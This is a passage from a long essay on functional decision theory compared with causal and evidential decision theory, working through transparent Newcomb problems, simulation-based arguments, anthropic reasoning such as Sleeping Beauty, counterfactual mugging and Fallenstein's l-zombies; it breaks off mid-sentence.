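A CDT agent would pay to bind herself to leaving the $1,000, but only until the predictor has made the prediction. An EDT agent would still be willing to pay after that, up until she looks in the boxes, because binding herself would be evidence that the box she hasn't yet seen is full. An FDT agent would never pay, since she is going to leave the $1,000 anyway.

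The weak point in the argument is the step from binding yourself to acting as though you had. Binding yourself before the prediction causes the million to be there, while leaving the $1,000 afterwards only loses you $1,000. A causal decision theorist thinks this difference is what matters, so she can consistently recommend binding yourself and reject leaving the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop following CDT in future problems but keep following it in any problem that had already begun. Some causal decision theorists consider this inconsistency over time rational. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce, citing a 2015 conversation for Joyce's view.

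Their other argument is that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, even though economists generally assume that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Suppose the predictor foresees the blindfold and predicts what the EDT agent will do while wearing it. She then faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see, she takes both and expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An FDT agent takes one box whether or not she can see that it is full, so she gains nothing from a blindfold.

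This result is embarrassing for EDT but not for CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without a blindfold, so looking doesn't reduce her winnings. The economists' principle is also less secure when other people respond to what you know. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver may do better if everyone knows that she can't see. We don't usually conclude from this that drivers who can see are irrational. An evidential decision theorist could likewise argue that doing worse when she sees the boxes doesn't make her irrational.

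### Good dispositions and rational acts

A critic can agree that it is better to be the kind of person who leaves the $1,000 and still deny that leaving it is rational. According to the Substack post, FDT's defenders need to give an argument against this distinction. FDT agents tend to end up richer, but Lewis had already replied on behalf of ordinary two-boxers, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". A character in *Riches and Rationality* adds that people who see different things in their boxes are not facing the same choice.

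Parfit (2001) gives the fullest defence of the distinction in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He argues against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in your interests to have. Schwarz thinks FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal, so Parfit's objections should matter for FDT too.

Parfit imagines that an armed robber is threatening to shoot his children unless he opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber leaves. Taking the drug was rational, but while its effects last, Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that crazy acts like this are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does, and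 burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it comes from a useful disposition.

That looks like a decisive objection to Gauthier, but it doesn't work against FDT. The robber leaves because of the drug, whether or not any manuscripts burn. An FDT agent asks what depends on each output of her function, and nothing good depends on "burn the manuscripts", so she can agree with Parfit that burning them is irrational. In the hitchhiker's case, the driver cares about the payment itself, so FDT recommends paying. Unlike Gauthier's view, FDT doesn't count an act as rational just because a useful state of mind produces it.

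Parfit has another objection that is harder to avoid. He suggests that Gauthier should perhaps claim only that it is rational to act on a disposition as long as having it benefits you. But being trustworthy helps you when you are making an agreement. When the time comes to keep it, you would often do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break your promise. To justify paying the driver, Gauthier would have to appeal to the good the disposition has already done, and Parfit sees no reason to keep acting on a disposition just because it was once useful.

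An FDT agent would say that she pays because she prefers losing $1,000 to dying, not out of loyalty to anything. When she imagines her function returning "don't pay", she imagines that she never got the ride, and so died. Parfit would say that the ride has already happened, whatever she now decides. So her answer will satisfy only someone who already accepts that she should imagine a different past when she imagines a different output.

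Parfit's argument also weakens the demand that a decision theory should recommend its own use. Suppose a demon rewards everyone who believes that, to act rationally, you must be called Bertie and be wearing a pink bow tie. Believing this would be in your interests, and a sensible theory would recommend acquiring the belief if you could, but the belief would still be false. By the same reasoning, CDT could recommend becoming an FDT agent and still be the correct account of which acts are rational. The predictor rewards people for what they will do, whereas the demon rewards them for what they believe, but this difference doesn't show that a theory must recommend its own use.

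### A cookie or a bonk on the head

Critics often describe the FDT agent as turning down a guaranteed $1,000, which Soares denies. Suppose someone offers you a choice between a cookie and a bonk on the head, and tells you that you will pick the bonk. The cookie sounds better, but taking it would make that statement false, and nobody has told you what happens then. You need to find out before you can compare the options. You should take the cookie if proving the statement false gets you two cookies, but not if it gets you a death in the desert.

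Soares thinks a hitchhiker at the cash machine is in the same position. If the driver is a perfect predictor, the hitchhiker's safe arrival amounts to a statement that she will pay, which she could make false by refusing. But the problem also specifies that people who would refuse die in the desert, so that is what she should imagine when she imagines refusing. Soares admits that this is a strange thing to imagine while standing in a city, but he thinks the strangeness comes from the problem, which shows her a consequence of her choice before she makes it. A full box B is likewise a statement that the agent will leave the $1,000.

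If a full box is evidence of what you will choose, it can also be evidence of whatever you make that choice depend on. Suppose you thought share prices were 50% likely to rise today, and you resolve to wait until the market closes and leave the $1,000 only if they have risen. If the predictor's 99% accuracy extends to choices settled this way, a full box should raise your estimate to 99%, and you should buy shares at once.

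With a perfect predictor, Soares's reply does answer the charge about a guaranteed $1,000. If the predictor can't be wrong, nobody ever takes two full boxes, so a critic can't conclude from the description alone that the agent refused $1,001,000. As the cookie example shows, imagining the agent taking both boxes requires giving up part of the description. A CDT agent keeps the full box and imagines that the predictor was wrong, while an FDT agent keeps the predictor's accuracy and imagines that the box was empty. The example doesn't show which of them is right.

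A predictor who is right 99% of the time makes the argument harder for Soares, because taking both boxes no longer contradicts seeing them full. Of every hundred people who would take two full boxes, about one finds both full and leaves with $1,001,000. Soares divides the problem into cases, as he did with imperfect twins. If the predictor was accurate, taking both boxes would contradict what the agent sees, so she should leave the $1,000. If the predictor made a mistake, she should take both. The accurate case has a 99% probability, so she leaves the $1,000.

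However, once the agent has seen that the box is full, it is no longer obvious that she should use the 99% figure. If she takes both boxes, the predictor has certainly made a mistake, so she might say, "If I take both, I'll just turn out to be one of the people the predictor got wrong." Soares replies that this wrongly treats the predictor's accuracy as something the agent controls. But a causal decision theorist can object that Soares treats the contents of the box as something the agent controls. Soares holds the accuracy fixed and lets the contents vary with the choice, while the causal decision theorist holds the contents fixed and lets the accuracy vary.

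At this point Soares is restating the FDT counterfactual without defending it. He more or less accepts this, allowing that one could fairly accuse him of being wrong about what would happen if the agent refused to pay. He objects only to the accusation that she gives up a guaranteed payoff. That rightly moves the dispute to what would happen if she refused, but a critic who thinks that a good disposition needn't produce rational acts can repeat that refusing would not have put the agent back in the desert, and that only the agent's earlier disposition could have kept her there.

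Ordinary English partly supports the critic. Schwarz asks what would happen if you took only a box that you can see is empty. The natural answer is that you would get an empty box. He grants that if the predictor is very reliable, you can also say that you would have found a million in it, because the predictor would have foreseen your choice. People do sometimes talk like that ("if she'd been going to refuse, he'd never have asked"), so FDT's way of imagining the alternatives has some basis in ordinary speech. But it is the less natural reading when the box is in front of you, and it is harder to accept when you can see a bomb.

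## A simulated chooser who cannot tell it is simulated

A causal decision theorist who sees a million dollars in box B takes both boxes because she is sure the money is there. If the predictor works by simulating people, she should be less sure. The predictor has to show the simulated agent a full box too, and that agent also believes the money is real. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't yet filled the real box, and will fill it only if she leaves the $1,000. An agent who can't tell whether she is the simulation therefore has an ordinary causal reason to take only box B. She doesn't have to imagine a different past, or suppose that her decision function returns something it doesn't.

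The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal published versions of this argument in 2005 and 2006, more than a decade before FDT. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson calls the argument the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. In 1979, Lewis named simulation as the best example of a predictive process, but Neal notes that Lewis didn't consider that he might be the simulation.

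### One real chooser and one simulation

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) works through the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where box B is opaque. The predictor scans you, fills box B if the simulated you takes one box, and then switches the simulation off. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that processes information as a conscious mind does is conscious. The simulated you then has thoughts just like yours, and nothing in them shows which of the two you are, so you give each possibility a probability of one half. Suppose you want the real person to have the money, whether or not you are that person. The real person's payoffs are then as follows.

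| You are | The other you takes | Payoff if you take one box | Payoff if you take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| real | both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| simulated | one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| simulated | both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If you are real, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the simulation did. If you are the simulation, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more, whatever the real person goes on to do. So:

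> U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A CDT agent therefore takes one box. She doesn't need to think the two choices will match, and would reach the same figure if she thought the other chooser was tossing a coin. Neal makes this point in a comment on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post that argues for the same conclusion. He compares the agent to someone who knows she descends from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. People often have to act without knowing exactly who or where they are, and this poses no special problem for CDT.

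The $499,500 is only half of the $999,000 that one-boxers gain over two-boxers when the simulation is accurate. The agent chooses twice, once in the simulation and once in reality. Each time, a CDT agent counts only the effects of the choice she is making now, while an FDT agent counts the effects of both choices because the same function produces them.

With transparent boxes, the odds that you are the simulation depend on what you would do. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation, always shows it a full box, and is right 99% of the time. If you would leave the $1,000, the simulated you always sees a full box and the real you nearly always does, so the odds are roughly even. If you would take both boxes, the real you sees a full box only one time in a hundred, so if you see one, you are over 99% likely to be the simulation. That gives a CDT agent a very strong reason to take one box after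 all. Schwarz says he is sure that he is real, but a good simulation of him would be just as sure.

### Ghosts

*Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, by the LessWrong writer eva, extends the argument to much cruder predictions. A "philosophical ghost" is something that has experiences but no physical existence, though it may believe that it exists physically. Characters in stories are ghosts, and so are the people you imagine when you try to guess how a friend will react. A ghost's choices can affect the real world. For example, if the colleague you imagine betrays you, you stop trusting the real one. According to eva, a CDT agent can reproduce FDT's behaviour by considering that she may be a ghost. When she faces a situation that FDT rules out, she concludes that she is inside somebody's prediction and does whatever most helps the real version of herself.

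According to eva, you can't rule out that you are simulated, because any argument that convinces you that you are real would also convince an accurate model of you. Suppose you choose "potato" as a secret password and never let anyone find out. The model has a secret password too, perhaps a different one, and feels just as safe. Rich, detailed experience doesn't prove that you are real either, since a crude model could simply include the belief that its experience is detailed. Some people think the predictor isn't clever enough to imagine how they think. Such people appear in eva's own predictions, where they often behave treacherously because they expect to get away with it, so eva trusts the real ones less.

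This is a good reason not to be completely certain that you are real, but it doesn't show that you should have much doubt. By eva's own standard, a valid argument only has to move people towards the truth on average. If one in a thousand of those who think "I am real" is a ghost, the other 999 are still right. Dreamers often believe they are awake, and you still have good reason to think you are awake now.

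To this eva answers that the size of the doubt doesn't matter. However faintly your ghosts exist, they have "correspondingly enormous leverage", because what they choose has effects in the real world. This can be checked for Newcomb's problem. Let s be your probability of being the simulation:

> U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

One-boxing is better whenever s is above about 0.1%. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes a similar point, that the chance to multiply the payoff by a thousand is worth taking even if the probability of being in a simulation is quite small. When s is 1%, one-boxing is $9,010 better, but when s is one in a million, it is about $999 worse. This is because the simulation can win the real person at most $1,000,000, however small s is. If box A held $500,000, one-boxing would be better only if s were above a third.

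The offset that eva describes does occur when there are many simulations, because you are more likely to be one of them but each has less influence. Suppose the predictor runs n simulations and picks one at random to decide what goes in box B. You are then a simulation with probability n/(n + 1), but each simulation has only a 1/n chance of being the one that counts. One-boxing is better by $999,000/(n + 1) on average, which is positive however large n is. The offset doesn't help a single faint ghost, because it can't do more than fill the box.

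In eva's worked example, the agent compares what refusing would save her if she is real with what agreeing would bring about if she is simulated, without using her probability of being simulated. This method is consistent and gives FDT's answers, but it is no longer CDT with uncertainty about who she is. The agent is adding up the effects of her decision function wherever it runs, as FDT requires.

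### Conscious, selfish, or never run at all

The Substack post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that you know you are not a simulated algorithm, because you are conscious and we can stipulate that the algorithm isn't. Neal accepts what this implies for CDT. If a detailed simulation is only a "zombie", which behaves like you but experiences nothing, you know that you are not it, so he would treat its prediction like a statistical one and take both boxes. But eva replies that ghosts only need to believe that they are conscious, so your believing it doesn't prove that you aren't one. A commenter on eva's post finds it incoherent to doubt one's own consciousness, and many philosophers would agree.

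Even if the Substack post is right about consciousness, knowing this won't make you richer. An accurate simulation also reasons "I am conscious, so I am real, so I should take both boxes", so the predictor leaves box B empty. If the simulation could tell that it wasn't conscious, it would reason differently from you, and the prediction would be unreliable. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past*, illustrates this with writing on the wall. If the writing told the simulation what it was, it could take one box, and the real person, whose wall said "you're the real one", could then take both and leave with $1,001,000. An FDT agent doesn't have to settle whether the simulation is conscious, because it computes her decision function either way.

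A conscious simulation may still not care about making somebody else rich. If you care only about yourself, nothing you do as a simulation matters to you, since the predictor is about to switch you off. Only the case where you are real counts, and there taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, so a CDT agent takes both. Carlsmith thinks this selfishness is consistent, and notes that decision theorists don't usually object to what people want. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* explicitly assumes that the simulation will work for the real person's benefit, and says the theory may fail at this assumption.

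Neal doubts that this kind of selfishness is coherent. Who you are changes from minute to minute, so if you don't care about someone almost exactly like you, it is hard to see why you should care about yourself tomorrow. eva makes a similar point by asking whether yesterday's you stole all your money. But the comparison isn't exact, because you will become tomorrow's self and remember today, whereas the simulation never becomes the real person. So a selfish simulation does seem possible, though it would have to be extremely selfish. Suppose that, as a simulation, you value each of the real person's dollars at a fraction k of one of your own. At even odds, one-boxing is better if k × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so you need to care only a little over a thousandth as much about the real person as about yourself.

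Another commenter on eva's post points out that a predictor could reward or punish the simulation directly. A simulation that expects pain for taking one box has a reason to take both boxes, even if it cares about the real person. Eva thinks the answer must be that a coherent agent cares only about what happens in reality, but concedes that this argument would also have to persuade a ghost who is confident she is real.

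The most serious difficulty is that a predictor may not simulate anyone. Aaronson doubts that a predictor could be reliable without simulating you. You might base your choice on whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an odd or even number of letters, so he calls predicting your choice "you-complete". He thinks anyone who can do it reliably must have a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. Neal adds that your choice could depend on whether your pencil breaks during a calculation. He thinks a predictor would have to simulate your thoughts and the room you are in to be right 99.99% of the time.

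But hardly anyone chooses boxes by counting letters, so a predictor can be wrong about the few who do and still be right 99% of the time. Soares argues in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* that the predictor only has to share your way of deciding this one question, not your whole mind.

When the predictor runs no simulation, Neal's CDT agent takes both boxes, because there is no simulated person she might be. She does so even if the predictor has worked out with pencil and paper what FDT recommends. An FDT agent still takes one box from that predictor.

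One could say the predictor's notes contain a very faint ghost of you. A commenter on eva's post asks, "Where do the faintest ghosts fade to nothing?" A rock contains no ghost of you. Two chimps fighting over a banana might contain a trace of two governments at war, since some of the same reasoning applies to both. The commenter thinks deciding where to stop is the same problem as deciding which processes are logically entangled with you. If so, eva's approach avoids this problem, which FDT has not solved, only when the simulation is detailed enough that everyone agrees it is a copy.

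### When CDT can follow the best plan

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine to what extent doubt about which copy she is can lead a CDT agent to the policy with the highest expected utility before the problem begins, allowing for how predictors and twins respond to it. They suggest that she might identify with a prediction even if nobody runs a simulation, because something that always acts as she does should count as a copy of her.

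One example is a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. She could achieve this by tossing a coin. If it lands heads, she fills box B at random, with even odds. If it lands tails, she simulates you and fills box B only if the simulation takes only that box. To decide what to do, a CDT agent needs to know how likely she is to be the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to answer such questions.

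Their standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half, because she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" say one third, because on average one waking in three follows heads. A halfer facing the 75% predictor assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

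With $1,000 in box A, both take one box. But suppose that box A holds $400,000. Someone planning in advance would expect $750,000 from taking one box and $650,000 from taking both. The two CDT agents calculate the advantage of one-boxing like this:

> Halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000
>
> Thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $67,000

The halfer takes both boxes and does worse on average. The thirder takes one, as the best plan requires.

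In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that when everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of her, the best plan is always one that a CDT agent can follow if she reasons as a thirder. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors and twins who are not exact copies, as long as their behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act. The agent treats each of them as someone she might be. She sets the probability of being in that position, and the influence she would have there, to match how the predictor or twin would respond to a small change in her policy. If she then expects to follow the best plan, she has no reason to deviate from it.

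However, worse plans can be stable too. Neal describes a predictor who runs three simulations and goes with the majority. Suppose a CDT agent is certain that all her other copies take both boxes. If she is a simulation, her vote can't change the majority, and if she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. So she takes both boxes, and if her copies reason the same way, the real one gets $1,000. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, even the worst available policy is stable. An FDT agent who chooses a whole policy avoids this problem because she compares the policies directly.

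The best policy against Neal's three simulations is for each copy to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%. If every copy always took one box, a single simulation that took both wouldn't change the majority, so there is a little to gain from occasionally taking both. This policy earns the real person eight cents more on average than always taking one box, and Neal's CDT agent can settle on it too. Neal argues that it refutes the idea that you and your simulations are one person who must make the same choice everywhere, since each copy randomises separately.

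Cooper and colleagues' method can fail when a small change in policy abruptly changes a predictor's behaviour. Suppose a predictor reads your probability of one-boxing from your brain and fills box B if it is at least 50%. The best plan is to toss a coin, because the predictor will then fill the box and you will also get the extra $1,000 half the time. But a CDT agent will only toss a coin if she thinks both options are equally good. She might think so if her probability of being the prediction exactly balanced the $1,000 against the $1,000,000. If the predictor put $2,000,000 in the box instead, tossing a coin would still be the best plan, but she would no longer think the options were equally good unless she changed her probability of being the prediction just because the prize had gone up.

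Cooper and colleagues prove a stronger result. They describe a single problem with a jump in which the best plan is unstable for CDT under every theory of this kind that meets two modest conditions. The first is that an agent must give some probability to being an exact copy of herself if one might exist, and must treat her act as making that copy more likely to do the same. The second is that she must give no probability to being someone who, on her policy, certainly never exists. Some of FDT's hardest cases involve choosers who are never run at all. Cooper and colleagues also show that their results fail if the copies' random choices aren't independent of one another.

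### Deciding without asking which copy you are

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, leaves out the probability of being any particular copy. He asks what Sleeping Beauty should do instead of what she should believe. Each time she wakes, someone offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Let x be the price in pounds. If Beauty gives all her profits to a cause, she counts both purchases when the coin lands tails:

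> 0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x

She should buy the coupon for anything less than about 67p, as a thirder would. If she cares instead about the average profit per waking, she counts tails only once:

> 0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 0.5 − x

Now she should pay at most 50p, as a halfer would. The coin has a 50% chance of landing tails in both calculations, and the prices differ because Beauty cares about different things in each. Armstrong argues that we can find the right decision without settling whether halfers or thirders are right. For a selfish Beauty, the answer depends on which other versions of herself she counts as "me", and he thinks the idea of "me" is less stable than it looks.

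These calculations assume that Beauty makes the same decision each time she wakes. Armstrong calls such an assumption a "linking", and he is interested in self-confirming linkings, which come true if the agents believe them. Suppose two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma both believe they will choose alike. Each concludes that she should cooperate, so they do choose alike. If they both believe they will choose differently, they still reason alike and make the same choice, so the belief is false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who will do the same. She then maximises expected utility given the linking, using only ordinary probabilities such as the coin's.

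In Newcomb's problem with one simulation, the real person and the simulation choose alike, so one-boxing gets the real person $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets her $1,000. The argument also works for a selfish agent, because she gets more by taking one box if she is real and gets nothing either way if she is the simulation. The selfishness objection is therefore a problem only for the CDT version of the argument, where the real person's choice has no bearing on the simulation's.

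Armstrong describes his theory as the version of updateless and functional decision theory for problems about copies. But his agents link their decisions by being willing to accept the link, whereas an FDT agent thinks the dependence exists whether or not anyone accepts it, so a predictor who models the agent correctly doesn't have to agree to anything. Armstrong also leaves aside links that are only probable, while FDT can handle a twin who is only 1% likely to be a copy. His theory needs a separate rule for dividing the gains between agents who aren't identical, and FDT has no rule for this either.

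FDT alone doesn't determine whether to be a halfer or a thirder. A participant in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* had heard updateless decision theory described as "FDT + a theory of anthropics". The added theory is that what matters is how much weight you give each outcome when you decide, and that it makes no sense to ask which copy you should expect to be.

Cooper and colleagues explain how the simulation argument differs from theories like FDT. A CDT agent who may be a simulation thinks she controls either her own body or the prediction, but not both. An FDT agent treats her choice as settling both, so she doesn't need to wonder which she is. Carlsmith gives a case where wondering wouldn't help. Twins face a prisoner's dilemma, one in a blue hat and one in a red hat, and each can see her own hat. A CDT agent in the blue hat knows which twin she is and defects. An FDT agent cooperates,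 provided the colour of her hat doesn't affect how she decides.

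## A coin that has already landed, and choosers who may never exist

In the game that Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a completely honest predictor tells you that she tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so she asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, she would have given you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You knew nothing about the game before the toss, and you will never meet her again. Because the coin landed tails, paying earns nobody a reward, whereas an agent who thinks she may be a simulation could be helping a real person collect one.

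Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth:

> 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, though, paying loses you $100 and refusing costs nothing.

An FDT agent pays. It asks what its function should return for the input "tails, and a request for $100", and because it doesn't condition on that input, its expected-value calculation still includes the case where the coin lands heads. The predictor need not be very accurate. If she recognises payers and refusers equally well, paying is better on average as long as she is right more than 50.5% of the time. Her honesty matters more in practice. If a con artist would tell everyone the same story and never give anyone $10,000, paying is worthwhile only if your prior probability that anyone telling you this story would be honest is above about 2%, and few strangers would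 meet that threshold.

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Paying can't cause a prize that depended on heads, and it isn't evidence of anything good to someone who already knows the coin landed tails. Yet LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both agents would see the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. In Nesov's example, even a CDT agent would pay if it had signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but you heard about the game too late to sign one.

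This case is harder for FDT than the full box or the ride out of the desert. The hitchhiker at the cash machine has at least been rescued, but the person facing the mugger has received nothing and never will. Soares's cookie argument doesn't help. With a perfect predictor, someone who takes two full boxes makes part of the description false. But this predictor asks everyone for $100 when the coin lands tails, so refusing to pay contradicts nothing in the description. Nesov also rules out a parallel version of you getting the money. He stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of the many-worlds interpretation, on which all physically possible outcomes occur, so the only reason to pay is an outcome that did not happen.

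### Reasons to pay

A commenter on Nesov's post asks you to imagine that the coin had landed heads. The predictor tells you that you would have received $10,000, except that she worked out you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since both outcomes were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person now, which requires paying when asked. Parfit would accept all of this except the conclusion that paying is rational, so the argument won't persuade anyone who already separates good dispositions from rational acts.

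Another commenter offers an everyday version. A lottery company has two $100 tickets left, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend who did you a favour, and you may want him to do it again. He would probably have handed over the winnings without working out whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. As with the driver in the desert, the main reason to pay may be that you owe a debt.

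Suppose instead that the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. People who would always pay leave with $9,900 for certain, and people who would always refuse leave with nothing. Paying looks clearly better, but this game tests a different part of FDT from Nesov's. An agent could condition on the coin having landed heads and still reason that her response to tails would match her response to heads, just as twins in differently coloured hats choose alike. She would pay in this game and refuse in Nesov's, because only Nesov's requires her to give weight to an outcome she knows did not occur.

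### Where the one half comes from

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks people who would pay where the 0.5 in their calculation comes from. They know the coin landed tails, so their probability of heads should now be zero. In FDT's formula, the 0.5 comes from P, the agent's beliefs before she takes her observation into account. But the formula doesn't specify how far back those beliefs date, or what they should have been.

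A commenter on Nesov's post shows why this matters by inventing "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. Let p be your starting probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p your probability of meeting the mugger. Then:

> U(pay the mugger) = (1 − p) × $4,950
>
> U(refuse the mugger) = p × $10,000

You should pay only if p is below about 33%. If you ignore No-mega because the mugger is the one standing in front of you, you are conditioning on what you see, and you should ignore heads for the same reason.

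Defenders can plausibly answer that someone who rewards refusers is no more likely than someone who rewards payers in the same way, so the two cancel out. But the decision to pay then depends on judging which strange predictors were likely in the first place, and meeting one of them doesn't help with that.

One might also treat the question as one about what the agent values. Suppose you care about a dollar in the outcome that didn't happen k times as much as a dollar in the one that did. With a prize of $10,000, you should pay if k is above 1%. With a prize of only $101, you should pay only if k is above about 99%. An FDT agent sets k at 1 and pays in both cases, gaining 50 cents on average in the second. Someone who cares a little less about the outcome that didn't happen would pay in the first case and refuse in the second, which doesn't seem foolish. Armstrong makes the related point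 that the right decision for copies depends on how selfish or altruistic they are towards one another.

### People whom nobody ever runs

The mugger's victim exists whichever way the coin lands, but Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, has also considered choosers who may not exist at all. Fallenstein calls a person who could have existed but doesn't an "l-zombie", or logical zombie, after the philosophers' "p-zombie", which has a normal human body and behaviour but no consciousness. An l-zombie is a program that would compute a person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anybody ran it, but nobody ever does. Fallenstein suspects there are no l-zombies, because an infinite universe would contain every possible person somewhere, but doesn't think we can be sure.

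In a smaller universe, almost all possible people would be l-zombies. If you couldn't use your own experience as evidence that you exist, you would have to conclude that you are almost certainly one of them. Fallenstein finds this unacceptable and responds by supposing that everybody follows the rule "I have experiences, so I exist". The rule is wrong only for l-zombies, who never have experiences, so everyone who actually reasons this way is right. Usually nothing in the world depends on what the l-zombies would have concluded, so their mistake does no harm.

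But sometimes something does depend on it. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, she asks you whether to save humanity or destroy it, and does what you say. If it lands tails, she doesn't ask. She works out what you would have said if it had landed heads, then saves humanity if you would have said "destroy" and destroys it if you would have said "save". Now suppose she tells you that the coin has landed heads.

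| Your answer on heads | If heads (0.1%) | If tails (99.9%) | Chance that humanity survives, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Save" | humanity survives | humanity dies | 0.1% |
| "Destroy" | humanity dies | humanity survives | 99.9% |

Fallenstein thinks the right answer is "destroy", as FDT implies, even though you know that the coin landed heads and that saying "save" would certainly save everyone. If the coin lands tails, the version of you who hears "heads" is an l-zombie, but the predictor still relies on what that version would answer. Suppose you reason, "I am conscious, so I exist, so the coin landed heads, so I should say 'save'." If it had landed tails, the predictor would have worked through the same steps, arrived at "save", and destroyed humanity. Your decision function has the same input whether you run it or she only predicts it, so it must return the same answer.

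On this view, you may use "I think, therefore I am" to decide what to believe, but not to leave tails out when deciding what to do. You should be certain that the coin landed heads and that humanity is about to die because of what you say. Fallenstein accepts this and advises you to be deeply sad about it. You shouldn't take comfort in thinking that you have probably saved everyone, because only the version of you who hasn't saved them can feel anything.

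This is much harder to accept than losing $100, though the reasoning is the same. People may resist it partly because they doubt the story. When Nesov's readers changed the mugger's demand from $100 to fifteen murders, one of them replied that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer. That is a good reason to refuse in any real case. But in the example the predictor is trustworthy by stipulation, and many people would still say "save".

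### Evidence that was always there

Fallenstein once thought that an agent should make this kind of sacrifice only if she could have wanted to commit to it in advance. Suppose the toss happened a million years ago, and on tails the predictor would have made the sky green. You, like everyone else, have seen a blue sky all your life. You have therefore always had evidence that the coin landed heads, and never had a reason to commit to a sacrifice that helps only on tails. In 2010, Fallenstein concluded that you shouldn't make the sacrifice.

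The same limit applies to defences of FDT that appeal to what a CDT agent would choose to become, because she would rewrite herself only for problems that have not yet begun. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, she would rewrite herself to cooperate with a copy if nobody had made the copy yet, but not if it already existed. These defences therefore can't justify a sacrifice in a game that began before she was born.

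Fallenstein later gave up the restriction because of l-zombies. If the sky had been green, the version of you who grew up under a blue one would never have existed, but the predictor could still have worked out what that version would do. That prediction doesn't depend on how long you have had the evidence.

FDT's formula gives either answer, depending on P. If P is what you believed at any time since childhood, it already includes the fact that the sky is blue, so tails has a probability of zero and you should say "save". You get the other answer only if you start from beliefs that nobody has ever held, in which the colour of the sky is still uncertain. A similar choice of P decided whether number 1 volunteers in the game with a thousand copies. It was easy to imagine an agent in that game who had not yet looked at her number, but it is much harder to say what someone who had never observed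 anything would believe about coins, skies and predictors.

### Can a program answer if nobody runs it?

Some readers think the idea of l-zombies is confused. A calculator that nobody switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9, even if we are sure it works. In the same way, an l-zombie is a program that nobody runs, so it never thinks or decides anything. If somebody runs the program to find out what it would decide, it stops being an l-zombie. So nobody ever thinks "I exist" and is wrong, and anyone who thinks it can rely on it.

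The usual reply is that you can often work out a program's output without running it. If you have seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can guess that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000. You can tell from reading a program's code that it would launch missiles, without launching any. Statisticians estimate how much a field would have yielded with a fertiliser it never received. A predictor could learn from someone's published opinions that he would pay the mugger, even if he never meets her.

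The objectors answer that a sufficiently thorough analysis amounts to running the program. Software that reads each program and determines what it would output if the computer ran it is an interpreter, even if the person who installed it denies that. Likewise, a predictor who followed every one of your thoughts would have run you, and you would again be an agent who might be a simulation. But a predictor who only needs to know whether you would say "save" or "destroy" can stop long before following every thought.

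The objectors are right that an l-zombie doesn't think anything, so if you are thinking, you can rule out being one. This weakens Fallenstein's version of the argument. But FDT doesn't require you to doubt your existence. It requires only that the predictor's conclusion on tails dep
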